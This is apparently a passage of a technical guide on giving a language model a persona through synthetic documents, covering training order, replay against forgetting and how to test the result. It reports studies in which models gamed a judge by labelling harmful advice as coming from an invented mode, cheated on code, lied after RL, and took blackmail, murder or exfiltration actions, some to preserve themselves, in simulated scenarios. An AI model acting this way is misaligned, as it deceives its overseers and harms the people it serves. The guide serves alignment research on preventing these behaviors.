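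This is the most encouraging result for the method, but it may be partly due to luck. A second model, trained on a new document set of the same kind and size, did much worse under RL.

The content of the documents mattered. O'Brien and colleagues wrote other sets in which quarantine mode changed nothing, or made the AI steer every conversation to baking or the Golden Gate Bridge. Under RL, these sets often failed to contain the misbehavior. In the supervised experiments, documents with worked examples of the mode worked better than documents that only described it.

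More documents didn't always reduce harmful advice. After supervised training, the rate was lowest, at 26%, with 300 million tokens of documents and rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that with so many examples, the model learned the misbehavior better than the condition attached to it.

The model also exploited a loophole by giving dangerous advice in some replies but labelling it as coming from a special mode. It invented a name for the mode because it couldn't write the real token. The judge had to give these replies no reward, or the model could have kept the bad behavior separate just by labelling it.

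A further experiment rewarded the model both for giving dangerous advice and for following formatting instructions. As intended, the model learned to follow formatting instructions outside quarantine too. However, adding similar instructions to the test questions brought back some of the misbehavior, and inoculation prompting was more robust to this change.

The boundary was weak in other ways too. In the supervised experiments, telling the model that it was in "simulation mode" raised the rate of harmful advice from 21% to 43%, even though the prompt didn't contain the token. After RL, none of the tested models correctly interpreted a prompt saying that they were not in quarantine.

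### Documents after RL or between rounds

Anyone who trains a released chat model on documents is usually doing so after the model's main RL. Khursheed and colleagues started from gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had already trained with RL, so their sequence was RL, documents, SFT and more RL.

The constitution training taught explicit preferences very well, but its broader results were mixed. Lying fell after training on the documents and SFT, then returned almost to its original rate during RL that rewarded following the constitution, even though the constitution's rules included honesty. Two of the three constitution-trained models also took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model in scenarios like the blackmail test. No version was trained on the documents before OpenAI's RL, so we can't tell how much introducing them late contributed to these problems.

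Grafting also adds the documents late, to a chat model that has finished training. Baines and colleagues did this to a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, using their documents on Python 4, the fictional programming language. The grafted model solved none of the Python 4 problems and rarely followed the language's rules. Their earlier models, which had ordinary chat training after the documents, followed the rules much more often. The chat training and test conditions differed, but the result is a reason to doubt that a model will use documents added last.

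After SFT on about 500 examples, Baines and colleagues ran RL on other problems, with reasoning and a tool for running code. The model's use of the rules shown in the demonstrations rose to over 70%, and its use of the other rules, which SFT had reduced, rose to about 20%. So RL doesn't always weaken what a model learned from documents more than demonstrations do.

### Advice for each kind of RL

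When **RL rewards the persona's values**, the documents and good demonstrations should come first, as they did in Anthropic's training. The RL environments should include tools and varied system prompts, even if most of the tasks are ordinary chats.

The effects of documents about well-behaved AIs in general can't be counted on to survive RL on mathematics, coding and other checkable tasks. The effects of documents about Marlow's own conduct in similar tasks are more likely to survive, though nobody has shown that they do. It would help to test the model before and after RL, using tasks in which it acts as well as questions.

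**When an RL reward fits several motives**, one option is to add tasks in which the motives lead to different answers and reward the answer that fits the persona. A few such examples had a large effect in supervised training on Dispatch, but the RL version is untested. If the model reasons before it answers, reading some of the reasoning can show which motive determines the answer.

When RL rewards behavior that the persona forbids, the reward needs to be fixed, because the documents will at best slow the damage. It helps to watch for reasoning that explains why a rule doesn't apply, since this may appear while the model is still learning to break the rule. Rewarding good answers in separate chats didn't stop cheating in code, so any reward for honesty should probably be given on the coding tasks themselves.

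When RL uses a bad reward that can't be fixed, inoculation prompting is worth trying first because it's simpler than inoculation midtraining and usually works at least as well. If midtraining is also worth trying, the experiment should repeat both the document training and the RL several times, and test the model with prompts that resemble the training prompts.

A developer who has only a finished chat model should train it on the documents, then use SFT and, if possible, RL that rewards the persona. The developer should test each important trait separately after every stage.

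## Preventing forgetting with replay

A later training stage can weaken a persona even if nothing in it opposes the persona. Neural networks tend to lose some of what they learned earlier when they train on something new. Researchers have studied this effect, known as catastrophic forgetting, since at least 1989.

If Marlow is trained on thousands of spreadsheet demonstrations after the persona documents, the demonstrations could weaken what the documents taught. If the documents come late instead, they could weaken the model's ability to chat, use tools or solve general problems. The usual remedy for both problems is replay, which means mixing data from an earlier stage into the current one.

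### How new training undoes old training

Each training step changes the parameters a little to reduce the loss on the current batch. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the new data, $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient of the loss on the earlier data, and $\eta$ the learning rate. For a small step of plain gradient descent on the new data alone, the old loss changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

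The step lowers the loss on both kinds of data if the two gradients point in similar directions, but raises the old loss if they point in opposing directions. A developer who watches only the new loss won't notice the increase. The same formula covers both of Marlow's risks, which differ only in which data came first.

Now suppose that a share $r$ of the training is replay. The change becomes

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\left[(1-r)\, g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}} + r\,\lVert g_{\text{old}}\rVert^2\right]$$

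The second term always reduces the loss on the old data. This term is close to zero while the model still predicts that data as well as it can, and grows as the model starts to forget. Replay therefore helps most with material that the model is forgetting.

In experiments on pre-instruction-tuning, Jiang and colleagues trained a model on practice questions until it answered almost all of them correctly, then trained it on the articles that contain the answers. Its accuracy on those questions fell to 30%. Llama-2 7B scored about as well on questions about the target films after training on the articles about those films, without practising the questions. The two figures come from different articles, but they suggest that the document stage removed most of the benefit of having learned the answers directly. Training on the questions and articles together prevented this.

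The model needed far less replay to keep the answer format. The 64 QA pairs left in the document stage were enough, probably because every QA pair uses the same format, whereas each fact may need to be replayed separately.

### Erased or just unused

A model can score lower on a benchmark without having lost the underlying knowledge. Prasanna, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, trained models on another model's answers to ordinary chat prompts. The models' scores on mathematics and other benchmarks often fell, although the prompts were unrelated to those subjects. A small amount of further training in the model's original reasoning style, also on unrelated data, recovered most of the loss. That data couldn't have retaught the mathematics, so the models must have kept most of the ability.

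In June 2026, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reported similar symptoms in model organisms, which are models deliberately given an unusual trait. Most did well on MMLU, but they followed instructions less well than the original models and had less consistent preferences. One model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. When forced to use the format, it still seemed to reason effectively.

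One of that model's developers explained in a comment that they had trained it in a format without reasoning, which probably caused the failure. Another commenter pointed out that we should expect a model trained to be poetic or flattering to follow precise instructions less closely. The results are a reason to test for side effects, but they don't show that training on documents usually causes them.

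Arcadia Alignment also found that models can mention material from their training documents when it isn't relevant. Among 18,584 completions from Qwen models trained on synthetic documents, 15.2% mentioned the fictional AI system or laboratory in those documents. In a sample of 300 such completions, 41% of the mentions were unrelated to the prompt, which amounts to about 6% of all completions. A developer should therefore check whether material from Marlow's documents turns up in unrelated conversations.

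Tests of the target trait can miss forgetting. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes two models that show the trained behavior at similar rates but differ greatly in general chat ability.

Training on a narrow set of chats can also damage skills that don't appear in those chats. Google DeepMind found that training Gemini 3 Flash only on synthetic chats, after its ordinary SFT, was much more likely to make it behave strangely. The synthetic chats contained no tool calls, and the model sometimes became worse at using tools. Mixing in the model's original SFT data helped a lot.

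To find out whether knowledge is erased or unused, a developer can start with two cheap checks:

- Measure the model's perplexity on the old documents, and ask about their content in several formats.
- Start the model's reply in the right format, or remind it of the relevant rule in the prompt.

If either check recovers the knowledge, the model hasn't lost it. If both fail, the developer can retrain a copy of the model on half of the missing facts and test it on the other half. Improvement on the other half suggests that the model had kept those facts but could no longer retrieve them.

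A few hundred examples may restore a skill the model has stopped using, but erased facts have to go back into the training data. Neither remedy fixes a model that has learned its persona but acts on a different motive, as the Dispatch model did after training on conflicting demonstrations.

### Whether a persona survives ordinary training

*Alignment Pretraining* tested this by training its models, after post-training, on another 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python tasks. The rate of misaligned choices generally did not change, including in the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs.

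This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the models had already trained on the multiple-choice questions, and the Python tasks came from the same family of data as their SFT data. Familiar data should produce smaller gradients and so less forgetting. The documents also didn't protect against harmful data. All the models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

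de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, got a less reassuring result. They started from two Qwen3-32B models that Li and colleagues had released with their work on model spec midtraining. Both had trained on demonstrations that reflect a philosophy of impermanence, which made them less likely to take harmful actions to preserve themselves. One had also trained on documents about the philosophy beforehand.

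Both models then trained on general prompts with answers written by Qwen itself. Nothing in this data contradicted the philosophy, but the harmful behavior began to return. At the worst point, the model trained only on demonstrations had lost 88% of its improvement over the original Qwen, while the model with documents had lost 39%. These figures come from one run each, and the model with documents had more training in total. Still, a gap this large is good evidence that documents can help a trait last.

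The two papers differ in too many ways for anyone to say confidently why they disagree. *Alignment Pretraining* used far more documents and measured multiple-choice answers, while de la Fuente and Conmy measured actions in simulated scenarios. A developer shouldn't assume that Marlow's character will survive a later round of ordinary SFT just because the new data look harmless.

### Replaying chats

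The same paper has the most useful experiment on replay during SFT. de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on 9,963 demonstrations of the philosophy, all written by Claude. For replay, they added 2,956 general prompts answered by the original Qwen, about 23% of all examples. They measured ability with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and harmful behavior as the average rate of murder and exfiltration in the simulated scenarios.

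| Training | GPQA | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Demonstrations written by Claude | 48% | 2–3% |
| Demonstrations written by Qwen | 61% | 12% |
| Claude's demonstrations, then replay | 71% | 41% |
| Claude's demonstrations shuffled with replay | 69% | 4% |

Replay restored the GPQA score both when it was shuffled in with the demonstrations and when it was added afterwards, but adding it afterwards removed the trait. The demonstrations were by then the older data, and nothing in the replay stage kept the model from forgetting what it had learned from them. Shuffling avoided this because neither kind of data came last. The figures for replay afterwards come from a separate, earlier run, so the exact difference is uncertain, but the 41% result is about as bad as no training.

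The GPQA score was 72% when Qwen wrote the replay answers, but only 39% when Claude Sonnet answered the same general prompts. In many of the failures, the model never reached a final answer. This comparison used one run, but it suggests that developers should have the original model write the replay answers instead of taking them from a stronger model.

GPQA tests only one kind of ability. De la Fuente and Conmy also point out that the replay prompts might protect reasoning on general questions but not on questions close to the trait. Marlow's replay data should therefore include tool use and long conversations as well as short answers.

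### Replaying pretraining text

When the new data are documents, developers usually replay pretraining or midtraining text. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replay greatly reduces forgetting in both base and instruction-tuned models. Some forgetting remains because a model has limited capacity, so no share of replayed text is likely to prevent it entirely.

Two of the main studies of persona documents used equal amounts of documents and replay. *Alignment Pretraining* did this in its final stage. Baines and colleagues, who replayed Dolmino, the midtraining data for Olmo 3, call it standard practice. It's a reasonable convention, but neither study shows that half is the best share, and the final-stage model in *Alignment Pretraining* still lost 6 points on MMLU.

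Replay can also help a model learn the new material. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained 150-million-parameter models on web text and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. They varied the share of web text in the second stage and kept the total amount of training fixed. For each kind of target data, the best share of web text lowered the loss on unseen text of that kind. To do as well without replay, a model would have needed 1.87 times as much target data for instructions, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code.

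The benefit depended on how unfamiliar the target data was. In related experiments, replay stopped helping when 75% of the target data had already appeared in the first stage. Documents about an invented assistant are completely new to the model, so replay might both help it learn them and protect its other skills. Kotha and Liang didn't test this, and their small models were too weak to compare on anything but loss.

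Kotha and Liang found that replay improved larger models. Replaying general chats while training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to navigate websites improved its accuracy by up to 4.5%. Replaying web text while training the base version on 200 million tokens of Basque improved its question answering by 2%. They didn't have Llama's original training data for either experiment, so they used public collections that resembled it. A developer without a suitable collection could have the model generate its own replay text, an approach that *Forgetting in Language Models* also explores.

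Replay doesn't make up for introducing material late. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* found that models exposed to specialist text during pretraining kept their advantage at every replay setting it tested.

### Which examples to replay

The variety of the replayed data matters as well as the quantity. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) compared replaying one old biography for every person with replaying two for each of half the people. The replay share was the same, but the model forgot noticeably less when everyone was included.

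Several newer methods are designed to avoid replaying what the model still remembers. *When to Review* (2026) schedules reviews of individual examples, adapting the spaced repetition that people use with flashcards. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) chooses replay examples by how much the model has forgotten them, and the share of replay rises during training as forgetting appears. The method matched or beat carefully tuned fixed shares and model merging across several models and subjects.

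The formula above suggests that this works because an example the model still predicts well produces almost no corrective gradient. A fixed share is simpler and good enough for a first run, but Replay on Demand is more attractive when the model has many skills to protect and the developer can't tell in advance which are easily forgotten.

There is less evidence about replaying persona documents during SFT. The experiments on facts suggest that replay should help the model remember what the documents state, and that a sample drawn from all the documents should work better than repeats of a few. None of the persona studies described here tests whether replay also preserves how the model behaves.

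A developer who tries this needs to count tokens. Suppose Marlow's documents average 500 tokens, each demonstration has a 100-token reply, and the loss averages over all unmasked tokens. If documents make up 10% of the examples, they supply about 36% of the tokens the model learns from, which could be enough to weaken the chat training.

### Other ways to limit forgetting

The simplest alternative is a lower learning rate. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* found that this greatly reduced the damage to general skills, while performance on the new task stayed about the same. It also compared several other methods, including LoRA and averaging the new model's weights with the old one's, but none removed the trade-off completely.

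In tests on Common Corpus, Kou and colleagues found that LoRA often preserved general skills better than their own three-stage method, but the model usually learned less from the documents. LoRA also doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. The Qwen model that fell to 48% on GPQA was trained with LoRA, while a version with all its parameters updated scored 50.5%.

Merging and grafting change the weights after training. Merging can remove some of the new knowledge along with the damage. Grafting avoids training the chat model on the documents, which is useful when nobody can repeat the original post-training. Baines and colleagues used grafting because they needed a model that could already reason well.

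But grafting doesn't guarantee that the two sets of skills will work together. The weight change was learned on the base model, and post-training has since changed the chat model's weights. The Python 4 graft, for example, solved no problems until it was trained further. A grafted model therefore needs the same tests of chat and tool use as a model trained directly on the documents.

Another option is to make the new training data resemble what the model would write itself. In experiments with Qwen3.5-4B, de la Fuente and Conmy took advice drafted by GPT-4.1 and had either GPT-4.1 or Qwen rewrite it to bring out a trait. The original model scored about 73% on GPQA. Models trained on Qwen's rewrites scored 67% to 69%, compared with 57% to 60% for rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet, but Qwen's rewrites produced a weaker trait than GPT-4.1's. In the larger experiment, replay avoided most of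 this trade-off because Claude could write the demonstrations while replaying Qwen's own answers preserved its skills.

### Whether RL forgets less than SFT

A similar argument suggests that RL should cause less forgetting than SFT. RL is usually on-policy, so the model trains on answers it has just written. These rarely include answers it was very unlikely to give, so RL tends to adjust existing behavior. SFT can train the model to imitate text to which it assigns very low probability, which takes larger changes.

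The rewriting results fit this argument, but they also suggest that RL may not be necessary. Qwen was rewriting another model's drafts, so its training data wasn't strictly on-policy, yet it kept most of its ability. A larger Qwen model's rewrites worked about as well. Forgetting may depend mainly on how natural the training text is for the model, whatever the training method.

Even if RL does less damage to general skills, it may not preserve a persona. Baines and colleagues found that the Charter had less influence on the model after RL without reasoning than after supervised demonstrations. The model could still have remembered the Charter, since a reward for picking the right crew doesn't require it to forget anything. A developer should measure skills, knowledge of the persona and conduct separately before concluding that one method causes less forgetting.

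### The cost of replay

If the documents supply $D$ tokens and replay makes up a share $r$ of all the tokens, the total is

$$T = \frac{D}{1-r}$$

This follows because the documents make up the remaining share, so $D = (1-r)T$. $D$ counts every pass, so reading 20 million tokens of documents five times gives 100 million. For that amount, the cost is:

| Replay share | Replay tokens | Total tokens |
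|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 million |
| 10% | 11 million | 111 million |
| 25% | 33 million | 133 million |
| 50% | 100 million | 200 million |
| 75% | 300 million | 400 million |

If the developer keeps the number of document tokens fixed, a small share of replay adds little to the run, but going from 50% to 75% doubles its length. If the developer keeps the total fixed instead, more replay means fewer document tokens. In a run of 100 million tokens, raising the share from 10% to 50% cuts the document tokens from 90 million to 50 million. A worse score on the persona could then come from training on fewer document tokens rather than from the replay itself.

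### Choosing the share with a small sweep

For persona documents, a sensible sweep would compare replay shares of 0%, 10%, 25% and 50%, with the same documents and number of passes in each run. With 10 million tokens of documents, the four runs use about 54 million tokens in total. Each model should then go through the same SFT, which may remove some of the apparent damage to chat skills.

The developer should test knowledge of the persona, conduct, general knowledge, conversation and tool use. The best share of replay data is the smallest one beyond which general skills stop improving, as long as persona scores stay high. If general knowledge recovers but tool use doesn't, more web text is unlikely to help, and the replay data should include tool transcripts. If training causes serious damage at every share, the next thing to try is a lower learning rate.

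For the SFT stage, the sweep can test replay shares of 0%, 10% and 25%, with the original model answering the general prompts. All the replay should be shuffled in from the start. It's also worth training each finished model on a few thousand harmless examples and retesting the persona, since two versions of Marlow that look equally good after SFT may not keep the persona equally well through further training.

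Forgetting can look milder in a short pilot than in the full run because it builds up as training continues. The developer should therefore test checkpoints throughout the full run before committing to a replay share. If general skills are still falling halfway through, going back to an earlier checkpoint and raising the replay share takes less work than repairing the finished model.

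## Testing one order against another

The published comparisons come from other models, characters and amounts of data, so a developer who wants to know which order suits Marlow will have to compare the orders directly. The developer needs to measure several things separately and use enough scenarios and training runs to tell a real difference from chance.

### What to measure

Recall of the description is the easiest to measure. Baines and colleagues used a multiple-choice quiz with 14 differently worded questions for each of the Charter's seven rules. Google DeepMind asked Gemini open questions, had a second model score each point in its answers from 0 to 2 for how well it matched a listed trait, and averaged the scores. A model that always names the same two traits could get full marks this way, so it helps to also count how many of Marlow's traits come up.

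Open-ended self-report means asking the assistant what it believes or would do, and the wording of the question matters. Kutasov and colleagues found a gap between answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and it persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a production model. A model that describes Marlow accurately but answers differently about itself may have learned about a character without adopting it as its own.

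A model's self-reports are a poor substitute for observing its behavior. *The Personality Illusion* (2025), which mostly tested models that don't reason before answering, found that their answers to personality questionnaires only weakly predicted their behavior. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that the relationship between self-report and behavior within individual models was inconsistent, and negative for several traits.

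Behavior tests should therefore put the model in situations unlike its training data, as Google DeepMind's four tests did. Some traits can only be tested over several turns, such as whether a model gives in when a user disputes its answer.

It also helps to challenge the trait in more than one way. Slocum and colleagues told models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the implanted fact over four turns. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text about it. Marlow's honesty might also pass one kind of test and fail another.

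The developer should run the behavior tests with reasoning both on and off. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model turned down unneeded resources and influence about as often as a model trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, it did so 30 percentage points less often. In a preliminary run, two of seven kinds of behavior clearly shifted while the overall score stayed the same, so each of Marlow's traits needs its own score.

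The last thing to measure is general ability, which Google DeepMind assessed by comparing chat responses and testing coding with tools. These two tests cover much of what an assistant does.

### How recall relates to behavior

Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Flash models learned to recall traits before their behavior changed, while in Anthropic's models better recall was accompanied by less blackmail. The two findings are compatible if knowing a description is necessary but not sufficient for a model to act on it.

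Recall is still a bad way to rank training orders. The Charter model that switched to seeking profit could still recite its rules, and the Gemini models trained only on chats behaved better despite weaker recall. A recall test is most useful for checking whether the model has learned the documents at all. If it hasn't, a behavior test is little help in deciding where the documents should go.

### An illustrative experiment

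The following experiment is invented to illustrate the design, and its token counts are only examples.

Marlow's description has ten traits. Demonstrations and persona questions cover eight of them, such as admitting mistakes. Only the documents cover the other two, which are leaving full notes when another assistant takes over and giving every time estimate as a range. Many assistants would leave good notes anyway, but few would always give a range, so the time estimates are the better test of what the model learned from the documents. The demonstrations should contain no handovers or time estimates, because a single-number estimate would contradict the documents.

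Every arm, meaning each version of the training under comparison, gets 80 million tokens:

- 20 million tokens of documents, mixed with 20 million of general text
- 2 million tokens of persona questions and answers, which is two passes over 1 million
- 8 million tokens of demonstrations
- 30 million tokens of general chat, with the last 5 million saved for a closing stage.

| Arm | Training before the closing stage |
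|---|---|
| Documents first | Documents, then questions, demonstrations and chat shuffled together |
| Chat first | Questions, demonstrations and chat shuffled together, then documents |
| Shuffled | Everything together |
| Questions first | One pass over the questions, then a second pass shuffled with the documents, then demonstrations and chat |
| Control | The same as documents first, but with documents on an unrelated subject |

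In every arm, the general text stays with the documents and makes up the same share, so the experiment doesn't also test replay. The control documents should have the same lengths and formats as the persona documents and come from the same writing model. Baines and colleagues used general text as their control, so their comparison can't show whether training on many model-written articles has an effect of its own.

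All five arms finish with the same 5 million tokens of chat. The developer then runs RL on each arm with the same prompts, reward and number of steps, as Kutasov and colleagues did from four starting points. The developer should run the full set of tests before the closing chat, after it, and after RL.

The two undemonstrated traits are the most informative, because the demonstrations may teach the other eight well in any order.

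| Result on the undemonstrated traits | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Documents first does best, and keeps its lead after RL | The documents give the model a character that later demonstrations bring out |
| Chat first leads before the closing chat but not after it | The model was mainly using what it had read last |
| Shuffled does best on both recall and behavior | Practising during reading connects the description to conduct |
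| Questions first does best on both recall and behavior | The explanation for facts carries over to personas: early questions help the model store descriptions in a usable form |
| Questions first does best on recall only | The questions taught the model to answer questions about Marlow, not to act like Marlow |
| The four persona arms are close together and beat the control | The documents matter, but their position matters little at this scale |
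| The control does as well as the rest | The documents added nothing that the demonstrations or the original model didn't already supply |

If the questions-first arm wins, a follow-up would be needed to tell whether the gain came from starting with questions or from mixing questions with documents. The follow-up would drop the initial pass over the questions alone and make both passes over them alongside the documents. Jiang and colleagues' tests of pre-instruction-tuning are a good model because most of them changed one thing at a time.

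Before running all five arms, it's sensible to train an existing chat model on the documents and check that it can learn the traits. Baines and colleagues skipped this at first and lost time. In their first version of Dispatch, the Charter didn't always determine which crew to choose, and models fell back on the cheapest one. A few easy test cases for each trait would reveal this kind of problem early.

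### How many scenarios

Suppose one order leads Marlow to violate its traits in 20% of scenarios and another in 15%. The usual standard is 5% significance and 80% power. If the orders were equally good, the test would report a difference 5% of the time, and if the 5-point difference is real, it would find it 80% of the time. The number of scenarios needed per arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

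where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the violation rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Here that gives $7.84 \times 0.2875 / 0.0025$, or about 900 independent scenarios per arm.

If 900 scenarios were spread evenly over ten traits, the two traits without demonstrations would get only 180 between them, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 11 points. Those two traits therefore need about 900 scenarios of their own.

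Comparing all four persona arms with each other takes six comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can correct for this with Holm's method, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more comparisons. The strictest threshold for six comparisons raises the number of scenarios needed to about 1,400. Choosing one or two main comparisons in advance reduces that number.

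Using the same scenarios in every arm can reduce the number needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. If the correlation between two arms' results were 0.5, about 450 scenarios would be enough. Sampling several answers to each question also helps. In one of Miller's worked examples, which has 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

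The scenarios have to be independent. Writing 150 scenarios in six wordings each doesn't produce 900 independent ones, because a model that fails one wording will probably fail the others. When Miller accounted for related questions in a reading test, the standard error was three times as large. Kaplan used six wordings per question and treated each question, with all its wordings, as one unit.

Developers can check the test setup with little effort by testing the same model twice. Kaplan did this for 40 versions of the two models studied. On one set of questions, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two cases, which is the number expected by chance. If the two scores for one Marlow model differ this way much more than 5% of the time, the developer should fix the test before comparing orders.

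### How many training runs

Testing a trained model on more scenarios makes its score more precise, but training again with the same order could produce a noticeably different model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), changing only the random seed, which controls things like the order of examples within a stage, moved one small Llama model's harmfulness score from 0.73 to 0.82. That was the most extreme case, and Kaplan's repeated runs agreed much more closely.

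The controls in the Dispatch experiment suggest that the variation can be even larger. Four Gemma 3 27B controls were trained on different amounts of general text and then on the same ambiguous demonstrations. In order of increasing text, they followed the Charter 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of the time. Each figure comes from 3,000 decisions, so sampling error explains little of the spread. The figures also don't rise or fall steadily with the amount of text, so much of the spread is probably variation between runs.

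If scores from repeated runs of one order have a standard deviation of $s$ points, detecting a difference of $\delta$ points takes roughly

$$k = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per arm. For a 5-point difference, that's about 6 runs if $s$ is 3 and about 16 if $s$ is 5. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives similar estimates for fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model: about 11 seeds per arm for a 6.3-point effect and 40 for a 3.2-point one. In that study, the variation between seeds was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe.

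Few developers can afford 16 runs of each of five arms. With three runs per arm and an $s$ of 5, the experiment could at best detect a difference of about 11 points. It can therefore identify an order that is much better or worse than the others, and the developer can choose among the rest by cost. Each repeat should cover the whole training sequence, because rerunning only the demonstration stage leaves out any variation from the document stage.

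### What can spoil the comparison

**Unequal passes.** Each arm should make the same number of passes over each kind of data. Keeping every arm's best checkpoint breaks this rule, because the arms will then have trained on different data. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) checked for this problem by shuffling the data that three ordered runs had used up to their best checkpoints and training new models on it. The new models beat a fully random baseline but not the ordered runs, so both the selection of data and its order had helped.

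**Learning-rate decay.** In most training runs the learning rate falls over time, so the last documents change the model least per step. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tested this on models pretrained on web text, with a fixed amount of mathematical text to add. When the learning rate fell throughout the added training, mixing the mathematics with web text gave a lower loss on mathematics than saving it for the end. When the learning rate was constant, saving it for the end was better. A developer could therefore wrongly conclude that Marlow's documents belong early, when they did worse late only because the learning rate was lower.

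*Straight to Zero* (2025) found that models trained at a constant learning rate strongly overfit to the end of their data, while models whose rate fell steadily to zero did not. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) found that, under some schedules, the best place for special data is well before the end of training.

The closing chat stage helps with both problems. The developer can keep the learning rate constant until that stage and lower it only then, so that every arm learns the documents and demonstrations at the same rate and ends on the same data. Baines and colleagues used a similar closing stage in one comparison, training a model on 90 million tokens of general chat, then the documents, then another 10 million tokens of chat. After this test, the developer needs to compare the best two arms again under the schedule planned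 for the real run, since the ranking could change.

**Masking.** Shuffling changes how much each answer token counts toward the loss, even if every arm uses the same mask. Suppose a batch holds 100,000 tokens, and the mask leaves a fifth of chat tokens and all document tokens unmasked. A batch of chats then averages the loss over 20,000 tokens. A batch that is half chats and half documents averages it over 60,000, so each answer token counts a third as much. The shuffled arm could do worse for this reason alone, unless the developer adjusts the weights.

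A document that shows Marlow estimating that a job will take "four to six days" already demonstrates the trait. Baines and colleagues sorted their documents by the label used to generate them, which missed some short examples, so it's safer to search the finished text.

Google DeepMind found that a model that can no longer use a tool may appear to be refusing on principle. Each harmful scenario should therefore have a harmless counterpart that needs the same tool, to show whether the model can still use it.

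Unusable replies can also distort scores. Before the Dispatch demonstrations, GLM-4.5-Air gained 17 points from the Charter documents, partly because 57% of the control's replies were unusable, compared with 26% for the model with documents. Among usable replies, the gain was only about 8 points.

**Awareness of being tested.** Marlow's documents may discuss how AIs behave in tests, which could make the persona arms better than the control at recognizing a test. Kaplan had two models rate how much each question looked like a test, and found that behavior had shifted at least as much on the most test-like questions as on the others. To run the same check for Marlow, the arms should be compared separately on the most and least test-like scenarios. The scenarios should also be new, because a model may have read about published ones during pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by using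 models whose pretraining had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario.
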